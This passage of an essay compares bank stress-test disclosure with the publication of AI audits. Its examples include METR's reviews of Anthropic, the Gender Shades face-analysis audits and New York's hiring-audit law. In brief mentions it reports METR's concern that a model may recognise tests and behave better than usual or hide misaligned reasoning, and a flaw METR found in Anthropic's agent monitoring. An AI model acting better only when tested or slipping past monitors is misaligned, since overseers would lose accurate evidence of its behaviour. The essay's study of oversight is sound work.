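4. They calculated how much capital (roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses) each bank would have left, and how much more it needed.

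The results for each bank came out on May 7. The 19 banks could lose about $599 billion, and ten of them had to raise a combined $74.6 billion, including $33.9 billion at Bank of America. The test assumed higher loan losses than in the worst years of the Great Depression, so it was hard to dismiss as a whitewash. The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, which made a run on a bank with a bad result much less likely.

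The Federal Reserve has published yearly stress test results for individual large banks since 2012. It also uses them to help set how much capital each bank must hold, so a poor result now costs a bank money directly.

### What investors learned

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used share prices to check whether the 2009 results gave investors new information. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected fell relative to the others. The dollar figures were therefore informative, whereas a list of banks marked "pass" or "fail" would have given investors little new information.

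Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) also studied later tests in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. Simpler studies average the share price changes across banks, which can hide investors' reactions. If good news lifts one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average change is zero. They therefore measured the size of each movement regardless of its direction. Price movements and trading volume were unusually large around the announcements, and riskier banks tended to be affected more. They found no sign that analysts did less research of their own because the government now published results.

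A price reaction shows that investors found the results informative, but the results can still be wrong. In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published stress test results for 90 banks, eight of which failed. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, keeping capital of 10.4% of its risk-weighted assets in the simulated downturn, more than twice the 5% required. Less than three months later it needed a government rescue, in which Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing.

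The test had measured whether Dexia had enough capital, but Dexia was in trouble because it relied on short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing. The scenario also left out a default by a European government, although fear of one was driving the crisis. Publication still helped, because the results listed each bank's government bonds by country. A sceptical reader could assume a Greek default and recalculate each bank's capital, which would have been impossible if only the pass had been published.

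American stress tests had a similar gap. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take part until 2024, but joining earlier might not have exposed its problem. Rising interest rates hurt the bank, and the main scenario for 2022 assumed low rates.

### When a vaguer report is better

Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, favour disclosure overall because it lets investors discipline banks, but they identify several risks. Banks may choose investments that look good in the test, investors may overreact to a public signal, and traders may stop doing their own research. The study of later tests found no evidence that analysts stopped doing theirs. Disclosure can also reveal which banks are weak, which can end the lending that banks use to insure each other against bad luck.

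In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) analyse this loss of mutual insurance and show that the best policy can be silence, full disclosure or something in between, depending on how bad things are.

A simplified example with ten banks shows why. Funding a bank costs investors 1, and they do it only if they expect at least 1 back. Five banks are strong and worth 1.4 each. The other five are weak, and only the regulator knows which are which.

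| Each weak bank is worth | Regulator says nothing | Regulator publishes every result | Regulator names a mixed group as "passed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | All ten get funding (average 1.1) | Five get funding | No improvement on silence |
| 0.4 | None gets funding (average 0.9) | Five get funding | Eight get funding (average 1.025) |

In the top row, which represents better times, investors fund every bank if they can't tell the banks apart, but refuse the five weak ones under full disclosure. In the bottom row, the average bank is worth less than it costs to fund, so investors fund none of them if the regulator discloses nothing, as nearly happened early in 2009. The regulator can then publish a list of eight banks that have "passed", made up of the five strong ones and three weak ones. Together they are worth 8.2 and cost 8. Adding a fourth weak bank would lower the average value to about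 0.96, below the cost of 1, and investors would refuse the whole group.

Investors are not cheated as long as they know how the regulator draws up the list. The strong banks bear the cost, because 1.8 of the 2.0 that investors would have gained by funding them alone now covers losses on the three weak banks. Any strong bank would therefore like to publish its own result to get better terms. If one did, the remaining seven would be worth less than 1 on average, and the pool would collapse. This is one argument for banning even strong banks from revealing their ratings.

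The example works only if keeping the weak banks open is good for everyone else, perhaps because their collapse would harm sound businesses and other banks. If a weak bank just wastes money, full disclosure is better. Investors also have to trust the regulator enough to believe its list, and they will trust it less after one of the weak banks it hid among strong ones fails.

### Publishing the test itself

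The Federal Reserve had long published stress test results but not the full models behind them. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued, arguing that this secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules. According to Hintze (2026), the banks complained that opaque models produced volatile results. A bank could be told to hold billions more in capital without being able to work out why.

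On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its rules for designing scenarios, and the 2026 scenarios. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the public would also be able to comment on future material model changes and on each year's scenarios. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal* reports that the board approved the proposals by six votes to one, with Barr voting against.

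Critics fear that banks will game a test they can see in advance, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*. Suppose two kinds of property loan are equally risky, but the model predicts losses of 4% on one and 6% on the other. Banks that know this will make more of the first kind, and risk will build up where the model is most wrong. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned that banks might all copy the official model and so share its mistakes.

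The Federal Reserve is making the changes gradually. It finalized the 2026 scenarios in February, after considering the comments. It kept existing capital requirements in place until 2027, when it may recalculate them with revised models, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

Publishing the method seems fair when a result has legal consequences, since a bank cannot contest a number it can't reproduce. An AI developer facing a fine over a test would have the same claim to see the method. When no penalty depends on the result, evaluators have better reason to withhold their questions until the test is over, to keep them out of training data.

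### Are AI evaluators like bank examiners?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) pointed to banking as a precedent for putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic likened the METR staff it admitted in October to resident bank examiners. Charnock and colleagues cite Werbach and Conti-Brown's *Supervising Risk* (2026) among the works that look to industries with on-site reviews. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) studies how supervisors with wide discretion and sometimes limited accountability often still work effectively, and applies this to AI.

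Much of the comparison between banks and AI developers holds. An investor reading a bank's accounts can see how much it has lent but not how carefully it chose its borrowers, and someone using a chatbot can't see how the developer monitors its internal agents. Both businesses can also become riskier within months, so a yearly examination may come too late. The research on banks suggests that on-site examinations and examiners based nearby produce better information. METR's discovery of the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring is consistent with this, though it is a single case.

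| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | A government agency | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Can the company refuse? | No | Yes |
| Response to a serious finding | Warnings, fines, limits on growth, removal of managers, closure | A private warning and a public report |
| Agreed measures | Capital and liquidity, defined in regulations | None yet |
| What the public reads | Formal orders and little else | Conclusions, with some of the evidence |
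| Main danger of publishing bad news | A run on a sound bank | Attacks on an unrepaired fault |

The largest difference is legal power. Julie Andersen Hill, dean of the University of Wyoming's law school and a specialist in bank regulation, made this point to CNBC, according to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Hill said that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company selects them and can ignore their conclusions. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto, but thought they could still force a company to make an informed decision before release.

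SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over reports, but the point about authority still stands, because a company can decline to renew an auditor's contract, whereas a bank can't dismiss the OCC. Closeness distinguishes METR from bank examiners less clearly, since Hill notes that people often accuse examiners of it too, usually after a bank fails.

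The history of bank supervision suggests that supervisors need milder remedies than closing a bank. Tarullo recounts that closure was the OCC's main legal remedy in its early decades, and officials often held back because it was so drastic. Congress later added other powers, including the power to order banks to stop unsafe practices and to remove their managers in 1966, and wider powers to impose fines in 1978. A government that could only ban an AI model outright would face the early OCC's problem. An order to keep unmonitored agents away from sensitive systems would be much easier to use.

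AI also lacks agreed measures of risk. Nobody can directly observe the chance that a bank will fail, as Tarullo explains, so regulators set rules for things they can count, such as capital. They chose these measures over decades, but the measures still miss some risks. Silicon Valley Bank appears to have met its capital requirements for most of the period before it failed. AI evaluators can count how many harmful requests a filter misses or how many actions escape monitoring, but they have no agreed way to turn those figures into a chance of catastrophe. For now, a published AI result should show the separate figures and present any estimate of total risk as an opinion.

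The danger of runs hardly applies to AI developers. Withdrawals can themselves ruin a bank. If customers leave an AI developer after a bad report, it may lose money or even close, which would disrupt any hospital or bank that had built its work around the model, but their leaving doesn't make the model more dangerous. There is also no good reason to list weak and strong safety filters together as "passed", because the people using the weak ones would bear the harm. The other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting candour, trade secrets and details of unrepaired faults, are reasons to remove or delay particular passages, but much weaker reasons to hide a rating.

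Bank supervision also gives the whole record to a regulator with the power to act on it, even though the public sees almost none of it. Most of the evidence behind METR's October assessment of Anthropic stayed private too, but no regulator automatically received it. If AI audits copied only the confidentiality of bank examinations, both the public and the government would be poorly informed. The 2009 stress test is a better model for public disclosure. Evaluators could run the same test at every large developer, publish the figures by name on the same day, and say in advance what a developer with a bad result would have to do.

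## Does disclosure change what companies do?

Banks that did badly in the 2009 stress test had to raise capital, and officials had announced this requirement before they published the results. Most audit findings have no such consequence, so their effect depends on who reads them and what those readers can do.

### Who could act on a finding

| Route | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Customers leave | They see the finding before they choose, it covers the product they would use, and they have an alternative |
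| Regulators open cases | Someone at the agency reads the finding, it points to a broken rule, and the agency has the staff to pursue it |
| Courts hear claims | An injured person can connect the finding to their own case |
| Staff object | They learn something management had not told them, and can speak up without losing their jobs |
| Rivals copy the fix | The report describes the fault in enough detail, and the rivals' systems are similar |

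The best evidence from other fields concerns customers and investors. Diners responded to restaurant grades and investors to stress tests, but both could act immediately and without giving up much. A job applicant who needs work can't easily avoid an employer over its screening software. The published audit figure may also not describe the job they are applying for. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that New York City's own example of a bias audit merges data across positions and employers.

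A company that expects to be sued over a bad figure has a reason not to publish it. Copying by rivals usually hurts the company that paid for the original work, though Cofone and Strandburg note that competitors may also build something socially valuable on what they learn. When rivals copy a safety repair, the public benefits even if they add nothing to it.

Companies can foresee the consequences of disclosure and fix a fault before anyone outside hears of it. Some of the effect of disclosure therefore occurs before anything is published, which makes it hard to measure.

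### Three named companies and two unnamed ones

The closest thing to an experiment on this question comes from audits of face analysis products. In early 2018 the Gender Shades study reported how often products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii misjudged whether a photograph showed a man or a woman. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not covered.

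Raji and Buolamwini report that all three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their products' error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

This is good evidence that the audit mattered, but it has gaps. Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first audit, so their progress over the same period is unknown. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% in 2017, it would have improved about as much as the named companies did. The named companies also received their results privately before the study came out, so the retest can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the publicity. And they knew which photographs the researchers used, so their gains on other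 faces may have been smaller.

Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades did not name, could have checked their own products for the same weakness when the paper came out in February 2018. Six months later both still had high error rates, which suggests that companies do not reliably act on findings about their competitors.

### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 should have produced far more evidence, because it requires publication. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

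The 95% of employers with missing audits did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions. A missing audit could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

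One company replied that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. The law changed what this company did, but applicants in other cities still faced the tools, and nobody had to make them fairer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours on a wider search. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They also compared the first year's audits with the second year's, where any improvement in the tools would show. They could find a successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the old one. There was little evidence of whether a vendor had changed its tool between audits, so a better impact ratio could reflect a fairer tool or just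 different applicants. After 16 months of compulsory publication, the audits could not show whether the law was working.

New York City also did little to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, which was the job of its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

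Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out many of these bias audits.) An employer that had posted a flawed audit could therefore expect a check, however light, while one that had posted nothing was not on the lists.

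The penalties do little to correct this. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, or $1,500 a day, and point out that discrimination cases can cost far more. An employer with a bad result might reasonably conclude that not publishing it is the cheaper risk.

The Comptroller's review was itself a published audit of a city department, and it had some effect. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence that non-compliance was widespread. But applicants seldom know that a tool has screened them, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

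Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Comptroller's criticism may have contributed to the change, but a new mayor with different priorities would explain much of it.

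### Audits of the large platforms

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act go to the European Commission, which does open cases against platforms, but its first cases did not result from the audits. The Commission opened proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta between December 2023 and May 2024, and platforms did not publish their first audits until late 2024. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. It had criticised all three in preliminary findings in July 2024, also before the audits were published.

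The audits may still have helped the Commission build cases it had already opened, but outsiders can't tell how much. The auditors' overall opinions are a poor guide to which platforms the Commission will investigate. Stripchat was the only platform to receive a fully positive opinion in the second round, and the Commission had opened a case against it in May 2025 over the protection of minors.

The overall opinions are also a poor measure of progress. A negative conclusion on one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a platform that cut its failures from 30 to one would still get a negative opinion. The many negative opinions in the second round therefore don't mean that platforms ignored the first.

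The implementation reports are more useful because they answer each recommendation separately. Their timing is also evidence against giving publicity too much credit. The deadline for adopting an implementation report falls two months before the deadline for publishing the audit, so a platform normally makes its commitments before the public sees the audit. A private report backed by the threat of a fine seems to drive these commitments, with publication as a further incentive not to reject recommendations without good reason.

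X responded to criticism in a way the law did not intend, by replacing its auditor.

### What Anthropic changed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented case at a frontier developer. In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought several steps in the argument were weak. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It recommended investigating more closely whether the model recognises tests and can hide misaligned reasoning.

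METR expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version. METR's published reviews cover both versions, which means Anthropic rewrote the text before the public could read the criticism.

Much the same happened with the February report on automated research. Besides the miscounted survey answer, METR objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It recommended a larger survey and other indicators that would give earlier warning. Here too, METR already knew roughly what Anthropic planned to change when METR published its review.

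Anthropic's next risk report, in August, estimated how much AI was speeding up its research. That fits METR's criticism closely. But the question was becoming hard to avoid by then, and Anthropic might have addressed it anyway.

A report can also improve without the model becoming safer. Correcting a miscounted answer, for example, helps readers judge the strength of the evidence but doesn't change the risk. The clearest change to Anthropic's safeguards was the repair of its agent monitoring, and private reporting was enough to bring that about.

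| Change | Timing | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fixed a flaw in its monitoring | Less than a day after METR found it | Private reporting |
| Anthropic revised its sabotage report | Before METR's review came out | Private comments, with publication expected |
| Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reviews | Five months after METR disclosed the veto | Publicity, private negotiation, or both |
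| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii improved their products | Within seven months of the audit | Probably publicity, after a private warning |
| An employer kept automated tools out of its New York hiring | By autumn 2023 | The duty to audit and publish |

Private reporting seems to be enough when a fix is cheap and nobody at the company opposes it. Publication, or the prospect of it, probably matters more when the fix is expensive or reduces the company's control. Five cases are too few to establish this, and people chose to write about them because something had changed.

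An auditor with many findings could run a randomized experiment to test whether publishing them makes a company more likely to fix them. It would report every finding to the company privately, publish a random half after three months and the rest after six, and compare how many in each half had been fixed just before the second release. Dangerous findings would have to be excluded, and with 40 findings only a large difference could be distinguished from chance. Because the company would expect every finding to be published eventually, the experiment would measure the effect of publishing earlier, not the effect of publishing at all.

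A simpler improvement would be for companies to publish a list of the recommendations they receive and what they did about each one. OpenAI's record of how it handled the assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss came close to this. Platforms must account for each of their auditors' recommendations, but no law requires Anthropic to do the same for METR's.

### When disclosure does harm

Empty reassurance is the best documented of the possible harms. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used scores from a random number generator. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

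Missing demographic data can make a good audit result unreliable. American regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign (the four-fifths rule of thumb). Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low the published ratios could fall if all the applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question. Under that extreme assumption, 70% could have dropped below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share was 28%, still far too many for a vendor to rule out bias.

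These studies show that companies make unsupported claims, but they don't show that applicants believe them. Wright's students had so much trouble finding the audits that few applicants can have found one and been reassured by it.

Evidence also suggests that employers publish selectively, but nobody knows how much. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios, possibly because it no longer used the tool. But 53% of the audits in Gerchick's larger collection contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one audit can contain many ratios, but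 plenty of employers and vendors evidently did publish unflattering results.

The fear that publication leads companies to narrow an audit's scope is based mostly on argument rather than evidence. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors are narrow, but the reason could just as easily be to protect secrets as to avoid bad publicity. New York's law raises a related worry, because an employer can avoid it by giving a tool slightly less weight in its decisions. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

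There is also no proof that publication will reduce the number of voluntary audits, and the most visible case suggests otherwise. Anthropic gave METR much more access in October 2026, after METR had publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in March and its evidence in May. But a company that refused an audit because it feared the report would leave no such record, so the known cases probably understate the problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack have acknowledged that this fear affected their own report.
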